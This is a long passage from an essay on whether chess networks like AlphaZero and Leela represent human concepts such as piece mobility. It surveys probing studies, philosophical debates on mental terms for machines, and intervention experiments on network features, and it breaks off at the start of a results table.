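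On Dennett's approach, AlphaZero's games are enough to show whether it is useful to say that it has beliefs about piece activity. Fodor's approach requires a state inside the network that represents piece activity and helps determine the move. Fodor's requirement fits the original question better, because comparing AlphaZero with human experts partly means comparing how they choose their moves.

Chandler quotes Dennett's own 1982 definition, on which a system represents information explicitly only if it contains both a structure with that meaning and a mechanism for reading the structure. A successful probe would not show that the network meets this definition, because the probe is the researchers' mechanism. The network needs its own, such as later layers that respond to the mobility signal.

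The definition also allows two ways for AlphaZero to know that trapped knights are bad. Certain activations might rise and fall with a knight's freedom and influence the forecast, which would make them a candidate for explicit representation. Or the parameters might lower the forecast in positions where knights are trapped, with no separate signal for how free the knight is. The knowledge would then resemble the early queen example, and a probe that found nothing would not show that the knowledge was missing.

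### What a name can hide

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who named parts of their programs after mental abilities. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" may persuade himself and others that it understands something. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's remedy, which is to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it understands anything. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking two labels. After "STATE-OF-MIND" was renamed "G1073", the program's knowledge of happiness looked much less impressive.

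We can do the same with the studies of AlphaZero by calling the output of a mobility probe "G0417". It is a weighted sum of activations that rises and falls with a number that Stockfish 8 computes from the squares that pieces attack. This is still an interesting discovery, but it no longer sounds as if AlphaZero has noticed that White's pieces are active. McDermott's targets named their programs after what they hoped to achieve, whereas McGrath and colleagues based the probe's label on a measured match, though the measurement supports only the match.

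Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, accept the psychological terms "memory", whose computing sense is well established, and "learning", which is broad enough to cover machines. They worry about richer terms, such as "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind", because scientists already disagree about when these apply to animals.

Shevlin and Halina's main example is theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, knowledge and beliefs to others. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it. An animal can pass many of the tests without it, by following a rule such as "others will go to the container where they were present when the food went in". Psychologists spent the next forty years designing experiments to distinguish theory of mind from this kind of rule-following. Then an AI system called ToMnet passed a traditional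 test after training only on the behaviour of simple simulated agents. Shevlin and Halina think psychologists would say that ToMnet reads behaviour rather than minds, but they still consider the result important because it showed that a system can pass such tests by reading behaviour alone.

The term "concept" is just as contested, and chess has the same difficulty. More examples of good play won't show whether a program has the concept of an active piece or many narrow rules that usually lead to the same moves. Researchers need positions in which the concept and the rules would lead to different moves.

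Shevlin and Halina also worry that words like "agent" suggest a moral status the machine may not have, though this matters less for claims about chess. Like Hewitt and colleagues, they think some machine abilities may need new words. Their most difficult point for chess researchers is that fully understanding how a machine works would not settle whether a rich term applies, since scientists still dispute what the same ability consists of in adult humans.

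### An unfair human standard

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner applies lessons from animal research to AI. Scientists who study animals have long guarded against anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits in other creatures on too little evidence. One traditional safeguard is Morgan's Canon, the rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. Buckner thinks these scientists have paid less attention to errors in the other direction, such as insisting that an ability take its human form. For example, someone might assume that only animals that navigate by sight can have a mental map, though a bat might build one from echoes.

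A worse error, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", is to score an animal or machine against a flattering picture of people. Much of psychology suggests that we are less rational, and know our own reasons less well, than common sense assumes. Buckner therefore separates what causes a decision from what would justify it. "White's pieces are more active" may justify a grandmaster's rook move, but it takes evidence to show that this thought produced the move. If it didn't, faulting AlphaZero for not choosing moves this way holds it to a standard that grandmasters don't meet either.

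Buckner also thinks critics undercount human experience. People would ordinarily count a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But if human vision takes in roughly ten images a second, the baby gets about 6,000 views of the toy, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. He suggests a fair count would be in the tens of thousands.

We can do a similar recount for the chess player who plays ten games a day for fifty years. At 80 positions per game, this player would see about 14 million positions on the board. AlphaZero's 4.1 billion training positions are nearly 300 times as many. But players also learn from positions they only imagine. If this player considered 44 positions before every move, like the master in de Groot's study, the total would exceed 300 million and the ratio would fall to about 13. This assumption is generous, since nobody could keep that up for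 ten games a day. AlphaZero's search also evaluates positions beyond those on the board, up to 800 for each move of its training games. If we count those as well, the ratio rises to roughly 10,000. We can't say how much more experience AlphaZero needed until we decide which positions count.

A fair comparison also requires similar test conditions. Millière describes a study in which people handled deeply nested sentences better than the language model GPT-2, but the people had received examples, instructions and feedback, and the model had not. When another researcher gave language models comparable help, they did better than people even on the hardest sentences. Similarly, it is fair to compare AlphaZero's network without search to a grandmaster who has only a glance at the board, and AlphaZero with search to one who has time to calculate.

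Under Buckner's argument, some failures still show a real difference between the network and a human expert. For example, a grandmaster given one glance at a bizarre position might see that a knight is trapped when the network misses it. But researchers have to test the grandmaster too, and much of the argument about AlphaZero relies instead on comparing measurements of a network with an untested description of a human being.

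### Clocks and tide tables

Some psychologists would go further and distrust the comparison altogether. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (Current Directions in Psychological Science, June 2026), van Rooij and Guest argue that AI systems are neither minds nor theories of how minds work. They point out that predicting something is different from explaining it. Tide tables predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them by the moon's pull. Similarly, a network that predicted every move a grandmaster made might be only a compressed table that predicts the moves without explaining them.

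They also warn against inferring that two systems share a mechanism because their internal parts correlate. A digital clock and a clock with hands both tell the time, and parts of one could correlate with parts of the other, but the two work in fundamentally different ways. This is a strong objection to treating a successful probe as evidence that AlphaZero thinks like a grandmaster. It is a much weaker objection to experiments that change the network's internal activity. Someone who turns a clock's gears and watches the hands move learns how that clock works, but would still need to run a similar experiment on the digital clock before comparing the two.

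There is also a good case for keeping psychological language. In *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers, we will find* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica recalls the computer scientist John McCarthy's view that mental terms are justified when they convey something that would be awkward to put any other way. When people say that a dog wants to go out, everybody understands that they don't mean it reflects on its desires. Kramnik's remark that an early AlphaZero underestimated its opponent's attacks works in the same way, and it briefly shows an opponent how to win.

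Jessica worries that people rarely notice when they stop speaking "as if" and begin to mean it literally. That is a reason to attach a test to each psychological claim. We can say the program "underestimates attacks" as long as it keeps losing to attacks it should have stopped. Adding "because it lacks our concept of king safety" makes a claim about the inside of the network, which needs evidence from there.

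### Three levels of explanation

The two clocks are alike in one respect and different in another. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated such respects into three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents the problem and what steps it takes. The implementational level concerns the physical machinery that carries out the steps.

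A simple endgame shows how two players can agree at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic one. White has a pawn on b4, four moves from becoming a queen on b8. Black's king is on g3, White's king is too far away to matter, and it is Black's move. Can Black's king catch the pawn?

One player counts moves. The king goes to f4, the pawn to b5, the king to e5, the pawn to b6, the king to d6, the pawn to b7, and the king to c7. When the pawn reaches b8, the king captures it. The other player uses a shortcut called the rule of the square. She imagines a square with corners at b4, b8, f8 and f4, sees that the king can step into it at once, and concludes that it will catch the pawn. Both players get the same answer, but no step of the count corresponds to imagining the square.

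A black pawn added on d6 blocks the king's only route that is fast enough, so White gets a queen. The player who counts discovers this, while the player who relies on the square alone still thinks the king arrives in time. They were using different procedures all along, but an ordinary position could not reveal this. Agreement between AlphaZero and grandmasters in ordinary games is therefore weak evidence that they choose moves in the same way.

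AlphaZero and a grandmaster differ at the implementational level, since one runs on chips and the other on neurons. They roughly match at the computational level, because both have the same task of finding good moves. The dispute is mostly about the algorithmic level, where whether they match also depends on how much detail the comparison includes. In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review, Dennett compares Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue. He accepts that the lines they examined must have differed dramatically, but denies that they chose moves by entirely different means, since both could recognise a kind of continuation as not worth pursuing and reuse earlier work. AlphaZero and a master likewise match in the broad division of labour but not in how many positions they examine, so anyone who says they think alike has to say how closely.

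### Four questions in place of one

These distinctions divide the question about AlphaZero and the grandmaster into four that researchers can investigate. Can a simple probe extract information about expert concepts, such as mobility, from the network? Does the network use that information when it chooses a move? Does it reason as an expert does, for instance by working out future moves? And does its knowledge apply to positions unlike those it trained on?

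The answers can differ. Tree rings carry information that the tree never uses, and the two players in the pawn endgame both use what they know about kings and pawns but proceed differently. No predictions follow from the position that standards must come first, so its row in the table gives the evidence its proponents would ask for.

| Position | Is the information there? | Does the network use it? | Does its thinking proceed alike? | Does its knowledge generalise? |
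|---|---|---|---|---|
| It shares the experts' concepts | Yes, for many concepts | Yes | In the ideas it uses, though perhaps not in every step | Yes, because the concepts reflect the game itself |
| It has useful signals but no concepts | Often | Perhaps, as a thermostat uses its metal strip | No | Poorly, outside familiar kinds of position |
| It has concepts of its own | Only in part | Yes, but it relies on its own concepts too | No, because it groups positions differently | Yes, including where human concepts fail |
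| Standards must come first | Compare the trained network with the raw input and an untrained network | Change the signal and see whether the moves change as predicted | Name the level and the amount of detail, and test people as well | Give people and the network the same unfamiliar positions |

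## Whether mobility and other concepts can be read from the network

Researchers have spent longest on whether a simple probe can extract expert concepts from the network. McGrath and colleagues first published their answer in November 2021, and much of the later work on chess networks copies their method or tries to correct it. Their study is now old for the field, and most newer ones examine Leela's transformers with other tools. But it is still the main evidence that AlphaZero itself, and not just a related network, encodes mobility.

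### From activations to a mobility score

McGrath and colleagues define a concept loosely, as any function c(z₀) of the position z₀. For mobility, the function is Stockfish 8's mobility score for the player to move compared with the opponent's. They used the other terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation in the same way and wrote 116 more functions themselves, such as whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen.

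They drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games, and removed duplicate positions. To train the mobility probe they used 100,000 of the remaining positions, and they tested it on 30,000 others. They ran each position through the network and recorded z_d, the list of activations after block d. The probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results:

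prediction = w · z_d + b.

Training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(prediction − c(z₀))² + λ‖w‖₁,

with the first part averaged over the training positions. The second part penalises large weights, as in Schut and colleagues' search for new concepts, and makes the probe sparse, meaning that it relies on few activations. Without this penalty, whose strength is λ, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidents of the training positions. The network's own parameters don't change at any point. The researchers trained a new probe for every concept, every block and every saved copy of the network.

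They scored the mobility probe by r², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean).

Suppose the true mobility differences in five positions are −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, and the probe predicts −8, −6, 1, 4 and 9. The errors have sizes 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so their squares add up to 8. The true values have a mean of 0, and their squares add up to 250. So r² is 1 − 8/250, or 0.968, compared with an r² of 0 for a probe that predicted 0 every time.

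For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers balanced the positions so that half the answers were yes. They then rescaled the accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A probe that is right 75 per cent of the time scores 0.5.

### Why the raw input makes a good control

The board fixes mobility, so the information is in the input already. A small example shows what the network could still add. Put a white bishop on g2 or f1 and a white pawn on e3 or e4, with both kings out of the way. The bishop can then move to this many squares:

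| | Pawn on e3 | Pawn on e4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop on g2 | 9 | 4 |
| Bishop on f1 | 7 | 7 |

A linear probe on the raw input can only add one amount for the bishop's square and another for the pawn's, so advancing the pawn changes the total by the same amount wherever the bishop is. But after the pawn advances, a bishop on g2 can reach five fewer squares because the pawn blocks the long diagonal, while a bishop on f1 can reach as many as before. The best weighted sum is off by 1.25 squares in each of the four positions, and its r² is 0.51.

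If some block of the network had an activation that was high only when a pawn on e4 blocked a bishop on g2, a weighted sum of that block's activations could get all four numbers right. The block would contain no more information about mobility than the input does, but a linear probe could use more of it. McGrath and colleagues point to a formal measure of this usable information, which is proportional to the r² of the best linear function. The finding is therefore the rise in r² above the raw-input score, since the example shows that a linear function of the raw input can score well above zero without accounting for blocking.

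The researchers also probed the untrained network, because even random parameters mix the input in ways that a probe might exploit. They then trained probes on random labels, which a probe could predict only by memorising positions, and the score was zero everywhere. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a similar check when they scored an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hex, subtracting the accuracy on a random control task. The AlphaZero controls support the claim that changes in accuracy come from changes in the network's representations, but they don't show which quantity the network represents.

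### What the probes found

For many concepts, accuracy was low at every depth until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. In the later copies of the network, accuracy rose through the early blocks and typically levelled off after the tenth. The appendix's plots for mobility, king safety and threats all show r² rising sharply at around 32,000 steps.

The rise with depth fits the architecture, because convolutions need several blocks to carry information across the board. A network that passed its input along unchanged would not show this rise.

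The probe also easily recovered Stockfish 8's total score, which combines all its terms. At the tenth block of the fully trained network, r² was above 0.75, so the probe's typical error was less than half the standard deviation of the score. The network never saw a human game, so this is a close match to a formula that people wrote by hand, though much of that formula is material.

Accuracy in predicting whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept rising through the whole network instead of levelling off, perhaps because the threat depends on the consequences of a move. Predictions of Stockfish's threats term improved for a while, then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. Stockfish's material imbalance term also became harder to predict with training, and it can't be read from the last block at all.

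The levelling-off after the tenth block leaves the second half of the network unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select moves or compute features that are not on their list. They also broke the activations into recurring patterns automatically, without specifying any concepts in advance. Some of the patterns made sense to people, but most of those in the later blocks did not. Lomasov and colleagues found a similar division in an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters, which reads each position as a line of text. They detected human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but less accurately in the deep ones.

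### The probe's worst mistakes

McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05 per cent of test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most inaccurate. In 12 of these, the probe predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take Black's in return. A count of the pieces puts White nine points behind, although the sides will be level after the next move. Shannon excluded such positions from his formula. Stockfish avoids the problem because its search continues through exchanges before evaluating a position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so the researchers suggest that its network has to account for the coming capture.

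If they are right, the probe's prediction differs from Stockfish's number in these cases because the network's activations reflect the position better than that number does. An r² below 1 would then not necessarily mean that the network represents the position imperfectly.

The errors could also arise because linear probes tend to pull extreme values towards the average. In games between competent players, one side is rarely a queen behind except in the middle of an exchange, so the probe would make large errors in such positions even if the network did not represent the recapture. Researchers could check this with positions where White has lost a queen and cannot win it back. If the probe overestimates White's score by as much there, it is only pulling extreme scores towards the average.

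### Mobility or something that goes with it

A side that is a queen ahead usually has more squares to move to, so a probe might predict mobility from material alone. Comparison with a probe on the raw input largely controls for this, because that probe can already count pieces by summing over the input planes. It can also learn that a knight tends to be freer in the centre than in a corner. Any accuracy gained by probing the trained network instead must therefore come from information about how the pieces affect one another.

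But several other concepts also depend on how the pieces affect one another. In Slater's sample of master games, mobility correlated at 0.83 with control of space. If that figure held for the Stockfish terms, a mobility probe would still reach an r² of about 0.69 (0.83²) on a network that encoded space perfectly but didn't encode mobility. Most readers would take that r² as good evidence that the network represents mobility. King safety, threats and mobility also became readable at about the same stage of training, perhaps because the three probes rely partly on the same activations, or perhaps only because all three concepts require the network to work out which squares each piece attacks.

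The decisive test would compare pairs of positions with the same pieces but different mobility. For example, moving a pawn from e3 to e4 gives White more space but cuts the number of squares the bishop on g2 can reach from nine to four. A probe that relies on material would predict the same mobility for both positions, and one that relies on space would wrongly predict more mobility after the pawn move. Only a probe that relies on mobility itself, or on something closer to it than space is, would rank the two positions correctly.

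Researchers could collect thousands of such pairs from real games, half in which the more mobile side has more space and half in which the less mobile side does. They would train the probe on ordinary positions, as before, and count how often it ranks each kind of pair correctly. A probe that scored 90 per cent on the first kind and 30 per cent on the second would be reading mostly space. They should run the same test on the raw input and the untrained network. McGrath and colleagues give one r² for each block and training step, calculated over all kinds of positions, so it can't show whether the probe is reading mobility or mostly space.

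The researchers say that no particular score establishes that a network "really" represents a concept. They accept that their probes capture correlation and not causation. Methods that test for causes existed, but the researchers avoided them because they would have required assuming a causal structure that might have misrepresented how the network works. That choice is defensible for a first survey of more than a hundred concepts, but it leaves open whether the network represents any of them.

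### Stockfish's terms as stand-ins for human concepts

Even a probe that passed the paired test would have matched only Stockfish's hand-written measure of mobility. The clearest evidence that such terms can badly miss a concept comes from Stockfish. Since version 12, the engine has had a neural network for evaluating positions, and the old hand-written formula remained available as an alternative for some time. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared the two in version 14.1 on 100,000 positions.

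A weighted sum of the hand-written terms explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. The match was especially poor for king safety. The hand-written king safety term is based on weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king and the opponent's attacking chances, but it was often too high when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. The network's evaluations of such attacks were more realistic. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network must understand king safety to assess attacks so well, but that it evaluates king safety in its own way.

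So a low score for "king safety" may mean that the formula defines the concept poorly, not that the network lacks it. Here the network is arguably closer to the human concept than the formula is, since a grandmaster would also see that a single rook check is often harmless.

Mobility is simpler than king safety, so its definition is probably less misleading. In version 14.1, the term counts the safe squares a piece can move to, which excludes some useless moves. But it still counts safe squares that are of no use to the piece, so a probe for mobility would score lower if the network ignored them.

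Human judgement would be a better target. Researchers could ask several grandmasters to rate the activity of each side's pieces in a few thousand positions, then train a probe on the average rating. The grandmasters' agreement with one another would be a sensible ceiling for the probe's agreement with them. If two grandmasters' ratings correlate at only 0.8, researchers shouldn't expect the probe's ratings to correlate much more strongly with either's.

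### Probing other chess engines

Hammersborg and Strümke first tested the probing approach on smaller boards in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022). In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), they repeated the probing on a family of older Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture. They probed 12 saved copies from different stages of training for eight yes-or-no concepts, with random labels as a control.

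Their results closely resembled the original ones, which makes it unlikely that the original findings were a quirk of DeepMind's system. The network first learned to encode whether it was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat. Concepts about pawns were stronger in the earlier layers. But mobility was not among the eight concepts, so the result most relevant to the grandmaster's remark about active pieces has not been checked in the same way. The closest evidence comes from Stockfish's network. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* reports that every concept it probed was easier to read after the first layer than from the input.

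Pálsson and Björnsson then tested whether a concept that is easy to read by probing is also important to the engine, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). For each of six concepts, they trained a version of Stockfish's network on data that excluded every position where the concept applied. For one version, for example, they removed every position in which only one side had two bishops. Each version played 9,000 games against the normal one.

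| Concept missing from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers designed the last concept to be useless, and its loss is within the margin of error. Chess books treat having two bishops as a much bigger advantage than having two knights. The game results are consistent with this, since losing the two-bishops concept weakened the engine about twice as much as losing the two-knights concept. Yet the probes were almost equally accurate for both concepts.

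Across all six concepts, the linear probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the loss of strength. With only six points, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in eight. The researchers also probed the version that had never seen the concept and took the difference between its accuracy and the normal version's. This difference correlated more strongly with the loss, at 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92 for a probe that was itself a small neural network.

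The comparison also suggests that a probe can detect a concept the network hasn't learned to represent. For the less important concepts, probe accuracy hardly changed when the concept was missing from training. A probe could pick out positions where only one side had two knights even in a network trained without any such positions. That network is very unlikely to have learned to represent them, so the probe must have been using information left over from the input or learned for other reasons.

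Pálsson and Björnsson probed a shallow network after only two layers. Most of their concepts depend on which pieces are on the board, which a probe can easily recover so close to the input. A probe is less likely to recover mobility from a network that hasn't learned it, because mobility depends on which pieces block others' moves. Their result therefore weakens claims about material or bishop pairs in AlphaZero more than claims about mobility, but it does show that a probe can be accurate even when the network never learned the concept.

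Probes can also miss information that a network contains. In the same study, the researchers trained a network to compress the 768 numbers describing a position into 32 and then reconstruct the original. The reconstruction was almost perfect, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly all the information. Yet as training went on, a linear probe got worse at determining from those 32 numbers whether White had a queen. The neural-network probe did much better.

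This makes it more plausible that AlphaZero kept the information captured by Stockfish's threats and imbalance terms after the probes stopped finding it. The explanation is incomplete, because AlphaZero has 16,384 activations per block and is under no comparable pressure to compress. A more powerful probe would help settle whether the information is still there, but it might do the chess calculation itself.

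Some human concepts are easier to find in the later layers of a network. Pálsson and Björnsson describe a study of Go networks by Tomlin and colleagues, who took keywords from human commentary on games. Probes found these keywords more easily in the later layers, and simple patterns of stones more easily in the earlier ones. The keywords stood for relatively abstract ideas, whereas many of the chess functions describe fairly concrete facts about the board. The apparent decline of human concepts in deep layers may therefore partly reflect which concepts researchers chose to look for.

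### Networks that never see a board

Recovering the board from a network's activations is much more interesting if the network, unlike AlphaZero, receives only a list of moves. After 1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6 3 Bb5 a6 4 Bxc6 dxc6, for example, the square c6 has held a black knight, a white bishop and a black pawn in turn. The list doesn't directly show which piece is there now, so the network would have to compute this from the order of the moves.

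Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with Othello, a game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the moves so far, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Small neural networks used as probes could recover the board state from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained model. Linear probes did badly, but in 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that they work well if the labels mark each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

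Adam Karvonen repeated the experiment with chess in 2024. His model learned to predict the next character in the written records of millions of human games, and a linear probe correctly identified the contents of about 99 per cent of the squares.

The list of moves fully determines the board, just as the board fully determines mobility, so the information-theoretic objection applies equally to models trained on move lists. Recovering the board from their activations is still important because it counts against the explanation that they have only learned which moves tend to follow which. If that were all they had learned, there would be no reason for their activations to reveal the board so clearly. Recovering mobility from AlphaZero likewise counts against the explanation that the network reacts to each piece and square separately.

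The chess studies could have the same problem that Nanda corrected. In Othello, the researchers' success depended on whether they happened to describe the discs in the way the network represents them. Mobility can be described in far more ways. The network might represent each piece's freedom separately, or only safe squares, or freedom near the enemy king. Any of these could produce a middling score for Stockfish's version of mobility, and the researchers could not tell from the score alone which description to try next.

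Later work, such as Schut and colleagues' search for new concepts and Lin and colleagues' 2026 study of Leela, has tried to avoid this dependence on a list of human definitions. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues instead altered Leela's activations and observed the effect on its moves, the kind of experiment that McGrath's team had put aside.

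## Whether the network uses what it encodes when it chooses a move

A grandmaster might give up a pawn to open a file for a rook. If the rook would gain nothing from the open file, the grandmaster would keep the pawn, so the judgement about the rook's activity helps to determine the move. A network could encode activity just as well and still choose its moves without using it.

### Predicting the forecast from six concepts

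McGrath and colleagues examined how well chess concepts predict the output of AlphaZero's value head. They took Stockfish 8's scores for material, imbalance, king safety, threats, mobility and space, and divided each by its standard deviation to put them on a common scale. Then they fitted the formula

predicted forecast = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b),

where c₁ to c₆ are the scaled scores, w₁ to w₆ are their weights and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, as the value head itself does. For example, if mobility had a weight of 0.3 and everything else were zero, a lead of one standard deviation in mobility would give a forecast of 0.29, and a lead of two would give 0.54.

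The researchers first tried a simpler version that used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They used positions in which the two sides differed in at least one of these numbers, and minimised the average size of the errors because minimising squared errors made the piece weights too low. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the conventional values in Shannon's formula, such as nine pawns for a queen.

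The weights for three of the six Stockfish concepts, king safety, threats and mobility, began to rise at about 32,000 training steps, when probes also began to find them. We would expect this if the network started to use the information as it became easy to extract. Space gained a fairly low weight late in training, while imbalance had a small negative weight and contributed almost nothing.

But the formula relates Stockfish's scores to the final forecast and leaves out the network's computation in between. Any good forecast will correlate with whatever helps to win. Suppose a program looked up the correct result of every position in an impossibly large table. The same fitting procedure would give a queen far more value than a pawn. It would probably also give mobility a positive weight, because the side with more mobile pieces wins more often, even though the table contains nothing about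 mobility.

The weights also can't separate the effects of concepts that usually go together. Stockfish 8's space term covers only safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, from the second to the fourth rank. If AlphaZero relied on a broader notion of space, the mobility score might match it better than Stockfish's space score does, and so get most of the weight. The formula describes the forecast, so it isn't direct evidence about the policy head, which proposes the moves.

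Researchers often cannot change one concept in a chess position while keeping everything else fixed, which would be the natural next step. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from an enemy piece. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so the move would change more than whether the opponent can capture the queen. Changing the network's activations instead avoids this problem but may produce an unrealistic state.

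### Winning with a bridge in Hex

Another approach is to build positions that a player can win only by acting on the concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* did this for an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The basic concept is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them, where filling either cell would connect the pair. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

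The researchers studied nine such concepts on a 9-by-9 board, at 21 stages of training. For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards per concept. On the boards without the concept, they used similar pieces but randomly scattered those that would have formed the pattern, so a probe could not succeed by counting pieces.

To test whether the program used each concept, they generated another 100 boards per concept. On a bridge board, they connected the bridge to the player's two edges and gave the opponent a chain that reached almost all the way across. The opponent then played into one of the bridge's two empty cells. The program won if it replied in the other cell and lost if it played anywhere else.

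By the end of training, the program won using all the concepts that help a player connect. The probes also detected these concepts well, slightly better when the pattern could win the game immediately than when it was only useful for later. But the program still wasted moves in a quarter of the tests on dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and the probes detected these cells less well. The researchers suggest that the program will waste a move if it can win anyway. If they are right, a program may ignore a concept that people find useful, even after training, when ignoring it doesn't affect whether the program wins.

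Performance on the test boards began to improve before the accuracy of the probes did. Tree search found the winning replies first, and the network learned to encode the concepts later, as it was trained to match the search. For a while, the program played as if it had the concept of a bridge, although its network hardly encoded one. This is a practical case of the problem with the chess program that brought its queen out early, so a test of the network's concepts should run with the search switched off.

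Combining probes with test boards gives stronger evidence than a correlation with the forecast, because the test boards require the program to act on the concept. But the researchers point out that a program could pass all their tests for connecting patterns by blocking whatever chain the opponent is about to complete, though its scores differed somewhat between concepts. They also didn't test whether the program misplays a bridge on the boards where it fails to recognise one. Without such a test, the state that the probe reads might play no part in choosing the winning reply.

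Boards like this would be harder to make for mobility. A bridge calls for one particular reply, but a player with more active pieces may use that advantage twenty moves later, or never.

### The same information with different moves

An experiment on another chess network shows that a network can still encode information that its moves no longer reflect. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, which is trained to predict human players' moves from the position and the players' ratings. At a low rating, it predicts a weak player's mistakes.

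The researchers collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 chooses a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at some higher rating. They probed the network for 172 yes-or-no concepts, including control of particular squares, the safety of the king and queen, and tactical patterns. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, and for a typical concept their accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between ratings. Yet the network chose the best move in 14 per cent of the positions when set to ratings below 1200, and in 89 per cent at ratings between 1800 and 1999.

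Next, they retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's activations into moves. On new positions, this raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14 to 83 per cent. The activations must therefore have contained enough information to find most of the best moves. In another experiment, they left the final layer unchanged and strengthened internal features associated with the relevant concepts, which raised the share to 43 per cent. Strengthening random features raised it to only 16 per cent.

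The steady probe scores may show less than they seem to, because Maia-2 processes the board in several convolutional layers before the rating has any influence, and the probes may be reading information left over from those layers. Jiao and colleagues also caution that their retrained layer shows what can be recovered from the activations, not where the network normally adjusts its play. And Maia-2 has to reproduce human mistakes, whereas AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to ignore anything that helps it win. Still, probes of the low-rated version alone would have scored very well on concepts that its moves mostly failed to reflect.

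### A checkmate in one move

Lin and colleagues went furthest in connecting information inside a network to its moves. They studied BT4, a Leela network with 15 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. Every layer has an attention part, which carries information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. The researchers trained a simpler replacement for each part, built from 16,384 features, of which only 30 can be active on any one square. They did not choose the features in advance, but named each one after training by looking at the squares where it was most active.

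To find out what a feature does, they changed its contribution to the network and let the remaining layers run as usual. In symbols,

h′ = h + αaw,

where h is the list of activations at a square, a is how active the feature is there, and w is the pattern that the feature adds to the list. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution. The effect on a move is its new probability minus its old one.

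Their main example is a position where White can checkmate at once. The white queen on h3 captures the pawn on h7, next to the black king. The king can't take the queen because a white bishop on d3 guards h7. A black rook on f7 can't take it either, because a black knight on g7 is in the way.

A club player should find the mating move, Qxh7. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles from the chess site Lichess, but it gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent. It gave the highest probability, 35.8 per cent, to fxg7, a pawn capture with check, and 26.1 per cent to Qxd7.

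One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. In this position it was active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7, because the knight blocks the rook. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn there. If they have interpreted the feature correctly, Qxh7 should now look like a blunder that loses the queen. The probability of Qxh7 fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent. A later feature that marks targets for the queen switched off completely at h7, and one that marks squares for checkmate by the queen or a rook weakened by about a third.

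Probes can't provide this kind of evidence. The feature carries information about the rook, and the choice of move depends on the feature in the way its meaning predicts. At least in this position, the network seems to represent which squares the rook defends rather than merely encode them.

The bishop's control of h7 also mattered. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carried information from the bishop's square to h7. When the researchers blocked this route in all three, the probability of Qxh7 fell only to 23.4 per cent, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Setting α to −2 lowered it to 0.7 per cent, but that subtracts twice what the features contribute, so the network may have been reacting to an unusual state as well as to the loss of the bishop's support.

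### An apparently irrelevant pawn

White also has a pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. When Lin and colleagues removed it from the board, the network began to strongly favor the mating move. They then put the pawn back and removed only the contribution of an early feature that detects it.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature removed from the network |
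|---|---|---|---|
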